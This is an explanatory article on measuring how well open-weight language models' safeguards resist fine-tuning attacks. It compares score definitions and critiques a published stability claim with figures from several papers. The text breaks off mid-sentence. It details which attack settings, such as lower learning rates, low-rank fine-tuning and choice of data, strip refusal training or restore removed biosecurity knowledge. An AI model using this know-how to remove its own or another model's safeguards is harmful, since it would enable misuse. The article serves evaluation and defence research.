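# Testing whether tamper-resistance scores hold across attack configurations, and what stable scores show

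## What a tamper-resistance score measures and what it depends on

A tamper-resistance score measures how well the safeguards of a downloadable language model survive a deliberate attempt to remove them. To produce the score, researchers train the model further on data that should break its safeguards, then measure how much harmful help it gives. A different attack, or the same attack at a different learning rate, can produce a different score, so readers can't tell from the score alone how much of it is due to the model rather than the attack.

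### Open weights and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a fairly short program and billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that little of this carries over to open-weight models, because anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch the filters off, and nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI rolled back an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that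 had over three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves, which an attacker can edit.

The usual way to edit them is fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a small new dataset. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss $L$ is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. At each step the training software takes a batch of examples $B_t$, works out for every weight which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weights $\theta$ a little that way:

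$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each parameter update. If a batch pairs harmful requests with helpful answers, these updates make the helpful answers more probable and refusals less probable.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers could consistently undo the defences of the time within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. To explain this, they quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which says that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top. Safety training is usually fine-tuning too, so a little more fine-tuning can remove the wrapper.

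The same goes for knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with 8 billion weights. The model correctly answered 70.5% of multiple-choice biosecurity questions, where guessing would give 25%. RMU, a method that suppresses a topic by altering the model's internal representations of it, reduced this to 31.2%. Fine-tuning attacks, by default 500 steps long, raised accuracy back to 64.9% on average, restoring about 86% of the accuracy lost to RMU. A few hundred steps seem unlikely to teach a model that much biology, so most of the knowledge had probably remained in the weights.

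Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that a defence can at most make this laborious. On this view, tamper resistance is a matter of degree, and a score means little without the attack budget, which is the number of fine-tuning steps, the amount of data and the number of tries the attacker had.

### Refusal and missing knowledge

There are two kinds of safeguard, and they need different tests. One is trained refusal, where the model has the dangerous knowledge but declines to share it. An evaluator tests this by sending harmful requests in ordinary language and grading the replies. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts with an automated grader. The grader scores each reply between 0 and 1 based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is.

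With the other kind of safeguard, the model lacks hazardous knowledge or at least cannot access it. The usual test is WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. It covers biology that is harmless in itself but closely related to hazardous work, and the model's error rate is used as its safety score. Grading responses to harmful requests could be misleading here, because a model without the knowledge may comply and invent the details, and a grader that looks for convincing answers may not notice. Using the exam to test refusal would be just as misleading, because a model that refuses to write out a protocol can still pick the right option.

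A defence can do much better on one test than on the other. TAR, the defence that Tamirisa and colleagues propose, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions after attack was 35.2% with TAR and 64.9% with RMU. For refusal, they ran five attacks and then tested the model with jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing). The jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% of the time with the ordinary model, a much smaller gain. These are the developers' own results from 2024, and O'Brien and colleagues cite later tests in which TAR did poorly against fine-tuning.

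There are also two ways to make a model ignorant. RMU suppresses knowledge the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed the relevant documents from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering works for whole technical domains but not for simpler propensities such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer if it was in the prompt, so an exam without such a passage measures only what is in the weights.

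O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can score 46% on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test, by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore made two new versions. The first has 868 questions and leaves out those that three other models could guess from the options alone. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options side by side. Some attacks that worked on the multiple-choice version failed on the second one. They suspect that these attacks had taught the model test-taking strategies.

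### One evaluation from start to finish

Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering attack on 21 open-weight models. Applying one of these attacks, harmful low-rank fine-tuning, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows how a score is produced.

They first measure the released model's StrongREJECT score and its accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. They then fine-tune the model on 1,350 harmful requests from an existing collection, each paired with a compliant answer, computing the loss only on the answers. This produces a second set of weights, the attacked model, which they test on the StrongREJECT prompts and the same 560 questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, uses a rubric to grade each StrongREJECT response on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the response is. They combine and average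 these grades to get the StrongREJECT score.

The settings of the training run make up most of the attack configuration.

| Setting | What it controls | Values that Hossain and colleagues used |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | How far the weights move at each step | 0.000001 to 0.001 |
| Steps | How many times the weights move | 16 to 1,024 |
| Batch size | How many examples stand behind each step | 16 |
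| Optimizer | The rule that turns the loss gradient into a move | AdamW |
| Schedule | Whether the learning rate stays constant or tapers off | Constant or cosine |
| Full or low-rank | Whether all weights change or only a small addition to them | Both; rank 8 to 64 |
| Prompt template | The markup around request and answer | Three formats |
| Seed | Random choices, such as the order of the examples | Not part of the search |

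Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) leaves each large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose scaled product is added to it, $W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 16, the attacker trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so the attack needs fewer computing resources.

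The settings also combine, so quoting only one can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues attacked for 10,000 steps with a batch size of 16, while *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) used 500 steps and a batch size of 8. Both used texts of up to 2,048 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' attack therefore has 20 times the steps but processes up to 40 times the text.

Later stages of the pipeline, such as grading, also affect the score. Hossain and colleagues regraded responses with a small model that they could run locally. Averaged over the malicious attacks, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.85 with the first grader and 0.76 with the second. This offset matters mainly because it differed between models. The same model with a defence called CRL, which reshapes how the model represents harmful prompts, scored 0.85 and 0.70. The defence therefore makes no difference under the first grader but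 seems to help a little under the second.

The capability exam, MMLU-Pro, had a similar problem. The TAR model scored 18%, against about 45% for the undefended model, but 22% of its responses gave an answer without the letter that the marking software needed. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model mark the responses instead, the score rose to 24%. Most of the gap was therefore a real loss of capability, with about 6 points due to formatting.

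### Four forms of score

Researchers condense such an evaluation into a number in at least four ways. In the definitions below, $\theta_t(m,c,s)$ is the weights of model $m$ after $t$ steps of a $T$-step attack with configuration $c$ and seed $s$. $S(\theta)$ is the safety of those weights on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest (for example, one minus the StrongREJECT score, or the error rate on WMDP-bio), and $U(\theta)$ is their general capability.

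The simplest score is safety after a fixed attack:

$$X_{\text{fixed}}(m,c,s) = S(\theta_T(m,c,s))$$

The averages of Tamirisa and colleagues are means of this quantity over many attacks, stated as accuracy and not as error.

A worst-case score takes the lowest safety over a set $C$ of configurations, with a utility constraint that throws out attacks which ruin the model:

$$X_{\text{worst}}(m,C,s) = \min_{c \in C} \; S(\theta_T(m,c,s)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\theta_T(m,c,s)) \ge 0.9\, U(\theta_0(m))$$

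Hossain and colleagues use this form, with 40 trials for most pairs of model and attack, but they take a maximum because they report harmfulness. The constraint matters because the most compliant model is sometimes badly damaged. Without the constraint, the harshest full fine-tuning of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. The constraint is also affected by any noise in the capability exam. For the TAR model, which began at 18%, a loss of one tenth is about ten questions out of 560.

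A third score counts the steps until safety falls below some threshold $\tau$:

$$X_{\text{steps}}(m,c,s) = \min\{\, t : S(\theta_t(m,c,s)) < \tau \,\}$$

A claim such as "resists 10,000 steps" is only a lower bound if safety never crossed the threshold during the test. If the evaluator checks safety every 100 steps, the score is precise only to within 100 steps.

The last form is the area under the safety curve over the whole attack:

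$$X_{\text{area}}(m,c,s) = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(\theta_t(m,c,s))\, dt$$

Dahlgren and Muhamed's tamper resistance integral (TRI) multiplies safety by capability at each moment of an attack and integrates the product over time. They use the whole curve because a model that lasts 400 steps before collapsing is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. In practice, evaluators estimate the integral from a handful of checkpoints.

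An invented example shows how far the four can disagree. Models A and B both start at a safety of 0.7 and end a 500-step attack at 0.3, but A stays at 0.7 until step 400, while B falls to 0.3 by step 100. At a higher learning rate, A ends at 0.1 and B at 0.2. Neither attack reduces capability much, and the evaluator checks the models every 100 steps.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack, first learning rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
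| Worst case over both learning rates | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Steps until safety is below 0.5, first learning rate | 500 | 100 |
| Area, first learning rate | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Models A and B tie on the fixed-attack score, B does better on the worst-case score, and A does better on the other two. Which model counts as more tamper-resistant therefore depends on which form of the score is used.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

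From here on, $X(m,c,s)$ stands for the result of any of these procedures. For a worst-case score, $c$ covers the whole search: the ranges of the settings, the number of trials and the utility constraint.

$X$ sometimes changes when $c$ and $s$ change, so it does not describe the model alone. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which 2% of the data was harmful. On Qwen3-8B, the tuning lowered the StrongREJECT score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The tuned model would look robust to someone who saw only this result, but every defended model in the same comparison scored 0.82 or more against the full-strength attack.

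Changing the attack configuration can change how models rank, because models can respond differently to the same change. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR held up unevenly against low-rank fine-tuning and against some learning rates outside the range it had trained on, as one would expect of a defence trained against particular attacks. Scores can also vary with the seed, so the team ran each attack three times with different seeds. The test questions and the grader affect scores too, but $X(m,c,s)$ omits them because evaluators normally hold them fixed.

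Even the part of a score that is due to $m$ may not measure tamper resistance. After malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B had a lower average StrongREJECT score than the base version of the much larger Qwen3-8B (0.76 versus 0.84), mostly because it wrote worse answers. The two models refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time), so the lower score doesn't show that the small model is harder to tamper with.

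Dahlgren and Muhamed found that their TRI was stable across several attack configurations and concluded that it captures "intrinsic model properties". Whether that follows depends on how much of $X$ is due to each of $m$, $c$, $s$ and the test itself, and on whether the model's contribution reflects its safeguards or something else about it.

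## A published claim of stability and the numbers behind it

Dahlgren and Muhamed base their claim about intrinsic properties on two comparisons. They attacked eleven models with four datasets and found that the models' ranking hardly changed across datasets. They also attacked one of the models at half the usual batch size, and its score moved by 0.022. Both comparisons are in the appendix of a short paper from April 2026 for the *Catch, Adapt, and Operate* workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The workshop's call for papers invited exploratory and unfinished work, so a complete set of checks would be a lot to expect. But the claim is general, and the published numbers are detailed enough to test part of it.

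### How TamperTest calculates a score

TamperTest is a program that runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating models. The user lists models, exams, attack datasets and training settings in a configuration file, and the program fine-tunes each model, stopping at intervals to test it. The imagined attacker has the weights and uses full fine-tuning to recover hazardous biological knowledge that the developer removed. Dahlgren and Muhamed call a model tamper-resistant if recovering the knowledge takes extensive fine-tuning and the model loses little general capability in the process.

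At each stop $t$, the program computes a tamper resistance score (TRS):

$$\text{TRS}(t) = \text{Safety}(t) \times \text{Capability}(t)$$

Safety is the error rate on WMDP-bio. Capability is the mean accuracy on three other exams: five subjects from MMLU, a general-knowledge test; TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods; and ARC, a set of science questions. Each exam uses the same 100 questions every time, which limits computation but leaves some sampling error in every score.

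The product of safety and capability is low when a model is very weak on either one. A model with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.1 gets 0.09, while a model with 0.5 on both gets 0.25, although both models average 0.5. An evaluator who cares more about one of the two can raise the factors to different powers.

The TRI adds up these products over an attack of $T$ steps:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{TRS}(t)\, dt$$

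As written, this formula doesn't give the published values. A model that held a TRS of 0.3 throughout a 500-step attack would get a TRI of 150, but the highest published TRI is 0.358. The published values only make sense if the integral was divided by $T$, which makes the TRI the average TRS over the attack.

The program tests each model before the attack and after every 100 steps, so it has six points from which to estimate that average. Dahlgren and Muhamed don't state how they join the points. With straight lines between them, the usual choice, the estimate would be

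$$\text{TRI} \approx \tfrac{1}{5}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\text{TRS}(0) + \text{TRS}(100) + \text{TRS}(200) + \text{TRS}(300) + \text{TRS}(400) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{TRS}(500)\right]$$

They multiply safety by capability first and average afterwards, and the order matters. Suppose a model has a safety of 0.8 and a capability of 0.2 in the first half of an attack, and the reverse in the second half. Its TRS is 0.16 throughout. Averaging each curve separately and then multiplying would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which rewards the model for being safe and capable at different times.

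### The eleven models

The table below gives the published ranking. The last column is the gap to the next model down.

| Rank | Model | Added defence | TRI | Lead over next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3-Mini-4K-Instruct | None | 0.358 | 0.024 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 | 0.013 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | LAT | 0.321 | 0.001 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | None | 0.320 | 0.004 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 0.316 | 0.019 |
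| 6 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | RR | 0.297 | 0.013 |
| 7 | Qwen3 4B | None | 0.284 | 0.007 |
| 8 | Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0.277 | 0.065 |
| 9 | Gemma 2 2B Instruct | None | 0.212 | 0.018 |
| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | None | 0.194 | 0.049 |
| 11 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | TAR | 0.145 | – |

Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs a model's internal activations during training so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbance. Representation rerouting (RR) pushes the model's internal representations of harmful inputs away from their original form. The other eight models have no added defence against tampering.

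The TAR model would look excellent on safety alone, with an average of 0.917 over the attack, but it ranked last on the TRI because its capability averaged only 0.144. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves pointed out that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting a model with noise, and that evaluators therefore have to look at capability too. Their table gives general capability before the attacks, while the TRI also counts what the model loses during them.

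It is debatable whether that loss should count against the model. A worst-case score with a utility constraint excludes attacks that break the model, whereas the TRI counts the same breakdown as a failure of the defence. The TRI's approach follows from how Dahlgren and Muhamed define tamper resistance, but a developer who wanted a model to become useless under attack would call the breakdown a success.

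TAR's safety score of 0.917 is also odd, because it means 8.3% accuracy on a four-option exam. A model that had only lost its knowledge of biology should score about 25%, the same as guessing. Much of the extra error probably comes from responses that the marking software couldn't parse as answers, so part of this "safety" may be the same breakdown that shows up as lost capability.

The two averages also confirm how the integral is scaled, because 0.917 × 0.144 is 0.132, close to the table's TRI of 0.145 for TAR. Elsewhere the paper gives TAR's TRI as 0.161, perhaps because one of the two figures is left over from an earlier run. TAR ranks last with either figure, but the difference of 0.016 is larger than five of the ten gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

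Small gaps matter most when Dahlgren and Muhamed compare the defences. They conclude that LAT has the best balance of the three and beats the undefended baseline, but its lead over that baseline is 0.005. All three defences start from Llama 3 8B Instruct, while the undefended model in the table is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later release with its own training. The 0.005 therefore mixes the effect of LAT with whatever Meta changed between the two releases. An undefended Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights is only 0.001 behind LAT.

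Some of the larger differences look more solid. Qwen3 1.7B scores 0.050 above the larger Qwen3 4B and 0.057 above the smaller Qwen3 0.6B, which Dahlgren and Muhamed take as a sign that tamper resistance doesn't depend on size. They suggest that Phi-3 ranked first because Microsoft trained it on high-quality synthetic text, by analogy with the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, but this is a guess because they didn't vary the training data. It also assumes that a high TRI comes from resisting the attack, which is a separate question from whether the TRI is stable.

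### The same models under four attack datasets

Dahlgren and Muhamed took their attack data largely from the work on TAR. They fine-tuned every model separately on each of the following:

- **Pile-Bio:** scientific documents on biology from the Pile, a large public collection of text.
- **CAMEL-Bio:** synthetic conversations about biology, which teach a model to follow instructions as well as the subject.
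- **Out-of-distribution forget set:** text on hazardous biology that the makers of WMDP compiled for testing whether models can unlearn it.
- **Retain-to-forget switch:** harmless text at first, then harmful text from some point in the middle of the attack.

All four attacks used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.00002, 500 steps and a batch size of 8, and differed only in their data.

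The results are shown in a bar chart with one group of bars per model and one bar per dataset in each group. Dahlgren and Muhamed describe the rankings as "remarkably stable" and say that Phi-3-Mini, Qwen3 1.7B and the LAT model did better than the others under every attack. They don't print the 44 scores behind the chart or any measure of how well the four rankings agree.

The statement is hard to take literally for the LAT model. If the TRI in the table is the plain average over the four attacks, LAT leads Llama 3.2 3B by an average of only 0.001. If LAT was ahead under all four attacks, its four leads would add up to less than 0.01, even allowing for rounding. It seems more likely that the statement means these three models were generally near the top as a group. The chart can support that, but it is a weaker claim than a stable ranking.

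Some of the agreement between attacks is also built into the method. Each model's starting score is measured before any attack, so it is the same in all four runs. If the TRI is calculated by joining the six points with straight lines, this shared score makes up a tenth of the weight. For a model that changes slowly, the scores at step 100 may still be close to the starting score. The questions are also the same in every run, so a model that happens to suit them has the same advantage under every dataset.

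The four datasets are still a useful test, because an attacker can choose between raw documents and conversations, and a defence could easily withstand one and fail against the other. If the top and bottom of the ranking stay the same across both, the differences between those models probably don't come from one peculiar dataset. The test is much less informative about models whose scores are 0.001 or 0.005 apart.

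### One model at two batch sizes

For the other comparison, Dahlgren and Muhamed attacked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with all four datasets at a batch size of 4. Its average TRI was 0.292, compared with 0.314 at a batch size of 8. They describe the safety and capability curves as nearly identical. The difference is given in the chart's caption as less than 0.02, but it is actually 0.022. The same model's score is also listed as 0.316 in the main table, not 0.314.

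They then compare the 0.022 difference with the spread of the whole table, which runs from 0.145 to 0.358, and conclude that the ranking is robust to reasonable changes of batch size. The difference is only about a tenth of that range, but the range depends on the lowest score, which came from a model that had broken down. The top eight models' scores are within 0.081 of one another, and 0.022 is more than a quarter of that.

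How easily a ranking changes depends on the gaps between neighbouring scores. The models ranked 3 to 5 are within 0.005 of one another. If Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.292, it would fall from fifth place to sixth, below the RR model at 0.297. Seven of the ten gaps between neighbouring models are smaller than 0.022, so a change that leaves the curves looking almost the same could reverse most of the neighbouring pairs in the table.

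Whether it would do so is unknown, because Dahlgren and Muhamed didn't rerun the other ten models at a batch size of 4. The ranking stays the same if the smaller batch lowers every score by 0.022, but it can change if only some scores fall. Llama 3.1 8B stays ahead of the RR model only if the RR model's score also falls by more than 0.005. Testing a single model can show only how much its own score changes, and a stable ranking depends on whether the models' scores change together.

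This affects the comparison of defences. At a batch size of 8, the undefended Llama 3.1 model scores 0.019 better than the RR model, so rerouting appears to do a little harm. If the same RR score is compared with the baseline's score at a batch size of 4, rerouting appears to help by 0.005. That comparison isn't fair because it mixes two configurations, but a fair one at a batch size of 4 isn't possible until someone runs the RR model at that size.

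The batch-size test also changes two things at once, the batch size and the amount of training data. If both attacks ran for 500 steps, as the default settings imply, the model saw 4,000 training examples at a batch size of 8 and only 2,000 at a batch size of 4. The attack with half the data produced the lower score. Smaller batches make each update noisier, which may damage a model slightly more, or the difference may be chance. A run of 1,000 steps at a batch size of 4 would keep the amount of data the same and help separate the two changes.

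### The settings that stayed fixed

Dahlgren and Muhamed didn't vary the learning rate, the optimizer, the length of the attack or the choice of full fine-tuning, and they report no repeat runs with other seeds. These are central parts of an attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines an attack protocol by the weights the attacker trains, the optimizer, the rule for step sizes and the random sampling of data. TamperTest held the first three constant, and the batch-size test affected the last for only one model.

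Tamirisa and colleagues measured how much the fixed settings matter for TAR. They ran 26 attacks on their biosecurity model, mostly changing one or two settings at a time, and tested its accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions after each attack. For comparison, the undefended model scores 70.5%.

| What the attacker changed | TAR's accuracy after attack | Did TamperTest vary it? |
|---|---|---|
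| Dataset | 24–30% | Yes |
| Batch size (32 or 128 in place of 64) | 24–28% | On one model, 4 and 8 |
| Optimizer: Adadelta in place of AdamW | 43–44% | No |
| Schedule: learning rate that falls and restarts | 52–53% | No |
| Learning rate: 0.000002 in place of 0.00002 | 60–61% | No |
| Method: low-rank in place of full fine-tuning | 62–68% | No |

Testing TAR's stability by changing only the dataset and the batch size would have produced accuracies within 6 points of one another, close to guessing. The same model loses most of its protection when the attacker makes the learning rate ten times smaller or switches to low-rank fine-tuning. Switching to either of two other optimizers did not have this effect and left accuracy at 24–28%.

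The pattern matches the simulated attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues used to train TAR. These attacks all used full fine-tuning with AdamW at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.00004, and they covered three of TamperTest's four kinds of data: Pile-Bio, CAMEL-Bio and the switch from harmless to harmful text. TamperTest's attacks are therefore very similar to the ones TAR was trained to withstand.

Other models may react differently. After the same 26 attacks, the RMU model's accuracy ranged from 54% to 71%, and changing the dataset and the learning rate between 0.00002 and 0.00004 alone produced that whole range. The smaller learning rate and low-rank fine-tuning gave 66–70%, within that range. So the fixed settings could matter a great deal for one model in TamperTest's table and hardly at all for another, which could change the ranking. These figures are accuracies, not TRIs, and a weaker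 attack might also leave TAR with more capability, so they don't show whether its TRI would rise or fall.

Using one optimizer and one learning rate for every model can also distort the comparison between them. *DETER* (2026) reports that fine-tuning is weaker when the attacker's optimizer differs from the one the developer used in pretraining, and that an AdamW attacker made slower progress against models pretrained with Muon, a newer optimizer. The attacker in that study therefore uses the pretraining optimizer, and the evaluators choose the learning rate for each model that reaches the target in the fewest steps. With a single rate for eleven models, one model may rank as more tamper-resistant than another only because that rate was less effective against it.

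Attack length is another setting that the evaluator chooses, but an attacker doesn't have to stop at 500 steps. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. In an experiment by Tamirisa and colleagues, the attacker's loss stayed high for a while and then fell. It fell later when they had trained TAR against longer simulated attacks. Two such models could have almost the same TRI in a test that ends before the attacker's loss falls on either, and very different TRIs in a test twice as long.

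Changing the seed can also reverse the ranking of two defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares BECON with RepNoise, a defence that pushes the representations of harmful text towards random noise. In one attack of 20 passes through the data, RepNoise had a better (lower) harmfulness score on the first seed, 15.7 against BECON's 27.5. On the next two seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored about 24.6 both times.

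## Choosing which attack settings to vary and how widely

TamperTest varied the dataset and the batch size, two of the settings to which TAR is least sensitive. An evaluator planning a new test can't know in advance which settings will matter for which model, so the natural starting point is a description of the attacker. That description determines which settings to vary, and the evaluator can then choose a range for each and a way to combine them.

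### The attacker and the budget

No score can cover every attacker, because someone with enough money could train a new model without any safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore leave out attackers who would spend a significant fraction of what pretraining cost. The attacker they consider has the weights and enough computing power for about 500 steps of fine-tuning.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a much stronger attacker when they studied how dangerous OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could become after release. This attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a seven-figure US dollar budget for computing, and can collect specialised data, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the answers it produces instead of giving it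 texts to imitate. Wallace and colleagues used it to bring the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero while keeping its general capabilities.

All 26 biosecurity attacks on TAR trained the model to imitate texts, so even stable scores across them don't show whether TAR resists the attacker that Wallace and colleagues had in mind.

The budget would also be better measured in tokens processed or GPU-hours, which are closer to the compute an attacker uses, since the number of steps means little without the batch size. O'Brien and colleagues report that their 10,000-step attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. If that is the time for one attack, each attack used 34 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 (on a slightly older type of GPU) to pretrain the model. One attack would then take roughly 0.2% of the pretraining compute, so an attacker could run dozens and still use far less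 than the developer did.

### What the attacker controls and what only the evaluator controls

Someone who has downloaded a model controls the whole attack configuration, including the data, learning rate and prompt template. They can also repeat an attack with several seeds and keep the best result. Only the evaluator chooses the test questions, the grader and the software that extracts an answer from the model's response.

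Settings that an attacker can choose need different treatment from settings that only the evaluator chooses. If a model's safety collapses at one learning rate, an attacker can use that learning rate, so the low score is a real finding about the model. A change in the score that comes from the evaluator switching to other questions is an artefact of the setup, because it gives an attacker no advantage.

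Such artefacts can change a ranking before anyone attacks the models. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model with a strong filter on its data and another with a weaker filter in the last phase of training. On the full WMDP-bio exam, the strongly filtered model scored slightly lower, with 39.9% correct against 41.2%. On the 868 questions that are hard to guess from the options alone, it scored higher, with 34.7% against 33.9%, but that gap is only about seven questions, so the two models may be equally ignorant. The reversal was larger between two other open models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 3.2 points above Tulu-3 8B on the 868 questions, but 3.5 points below it on the version that never shows the options side by side.

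It makes sense to keep the questions, grader and answer parser fixed while varying the attack. The evaluator can then repeat a few of the attacks with a second grader or question set to see how much the scores depend on that choice.

Some settings could belong to either group. The evaluator writes the test prompt, but an attacker who has relevant documents can paste them into it. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage containing the answer. Whether to include that attack depends on the attacker described at the start. The attack may matter less than it seems, because someone who already has the passage could read it without the model's help.

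The choice of data also matters, since many attackers won't have a collection of hazardous text. Two of the attacks by Tamirisa and colleagues used only text from outside the restricted topic. After these attacks, the RMU model answered 68% and 60% of the biosecurity questions correctly, up from 31%. A test that used only hazardous data would miss this easier kind of attack.

### Choosing ranges before seeing the results

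A useful range for the learning rate starts where the attack is too weak to undo an ordinary safeguard and ends where it ruins the model's general capability. An attacker would choose a rate between the two. The values are best spaced by a constant factor, such as three or ten, because the ratio between two learning rates is what matters. Tamirisa and colleagues' highest rate was 20 times their lowest, and Hossain and colleagues' was 1,000 times theirs.

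The evaluator can find both ends of the range by testing a model without the defence, so that the defended model's results can't influence the choice. It also helps to write down the ranges, the number of runs and the scoring rule before attacking the defended model. Otherwise the evaluator could easily stop widening a range once the defence looks good, or keep widening it until the defence fails.

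Averages are particularly sensitive to which attacks are included. In biosecurity, 18 of the 26 attacks left TAR at 24–30% accuracy, with a mean of about 25%. The other eight left it at 43–68%, with a mean of about 55%. The published average of 35% depends on this 18-to-8 split. With equal numbers of each kind, the same model would have averaged about 40%.

Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of these attacks early on, but added some later after finding that they broke intermediate versions of TAR. Adding attacks like this is a good way to look for weaknesses, but each addition changes what the average measures. An evaluator can keep the average comparable by calculating it from the original list and reporting later attacks separately.

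Published attacks differ greatly in length. O'Brien and colleagues compared the longest runs in eleven papers, including their own, on fine-tuning models with at least a billion weights to draw out biological information. The longest run was 8 steps in a 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues and 10,000 in O'Brien and colleagues' own paper, with a median of 500 across the eleven. In four of the papers, no run exceeded 20 steps. The table below shows five of the papers, including one by Łucki and colleagues (2024) and one by Muhamed and colleagues (2025). The last column is the largest number of steps multiplied by the largest batch size. These may come from different experiments, so the product is an upper limit.

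| Paper | Most steps | Largest batch | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 398 | 32 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

Łucki and colleagues ran more than seven times as many steps as Muhamed and colleagues, but may have processed only a quarter as many examples. O'Brien and colleagues warn that even this comparison is rough, because the models, data and text lengths also differ. The papers also have different aims. An attack that breaks a model in eight steps is strong evidence against its safeguards, but a failed eight-step attack is hardly evidence for them.

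A long attack doesn't make up for a narrow range of other settings. O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with low-rank fine-tuning, always at a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 16. They also tried mixing harmless text into the attack data, but dropped this when it didn't make the attack stronger. Their filtered models did well against long attacks at this learning rate, but they didn't test other rates in these experiments.

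### One setting at a time, a full grid or a random sample

The systematic design that takes the least compute starts from a base configuration and changes one setting in each run. With $k$ settings and $v$ values for each, it needs $1 + k(v-1)$ runs. A full grid tries every combination and needs $v^k$ runs. For six settings with four values each, changing one setting at a time takes 19 runs, while the full grid takes 4,096. If each run took 34 GPU-hours, the grid for one model and one seed would take about nine times as much compute as training O'Brien and colleagues' model from scratch.

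Tamirisa and colleagues' biosecurity suite mostly changes one setting at a time from a base attack that uses Pile-Bio, AdamW, a constant learning-rate schedule, a batch size of 64 and full fine-tuning. They ran most variations at two learning rates. The suite covers four datasets, four optimizers, three learning rates, three schedules, three batch sizes and two fine-tuning methods. A full grid of these values would have 864 attacks, and they ran 26, or 3%. The paper's text lists the number of steps among the settings they changed, but all 26 attacks in its table ran for 500 steps.

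This design shows which setting caused a change. The low-rank attacks differ from the base attack only in the training method, so the method must have raised TAR's accuracy from 25% to over 60%. However, it can't reveal failures that appear only when two settings change together.

Suppose an evaluator tests a hypothetical model at three learning rates and three attack lengths. The table shows its safety after each attack, on a scale where 1 is safest.

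| Learning rate | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.00003 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 0.0001 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

If the base attack is the one in the top left corner, changing one setting at a time covers only the first row and the first column. The five scores lie between 0.69 and 0.72, so the model looks both safe and stable. If the effects of the two settings simply added up, safety after the attack in the bottom right corner would be

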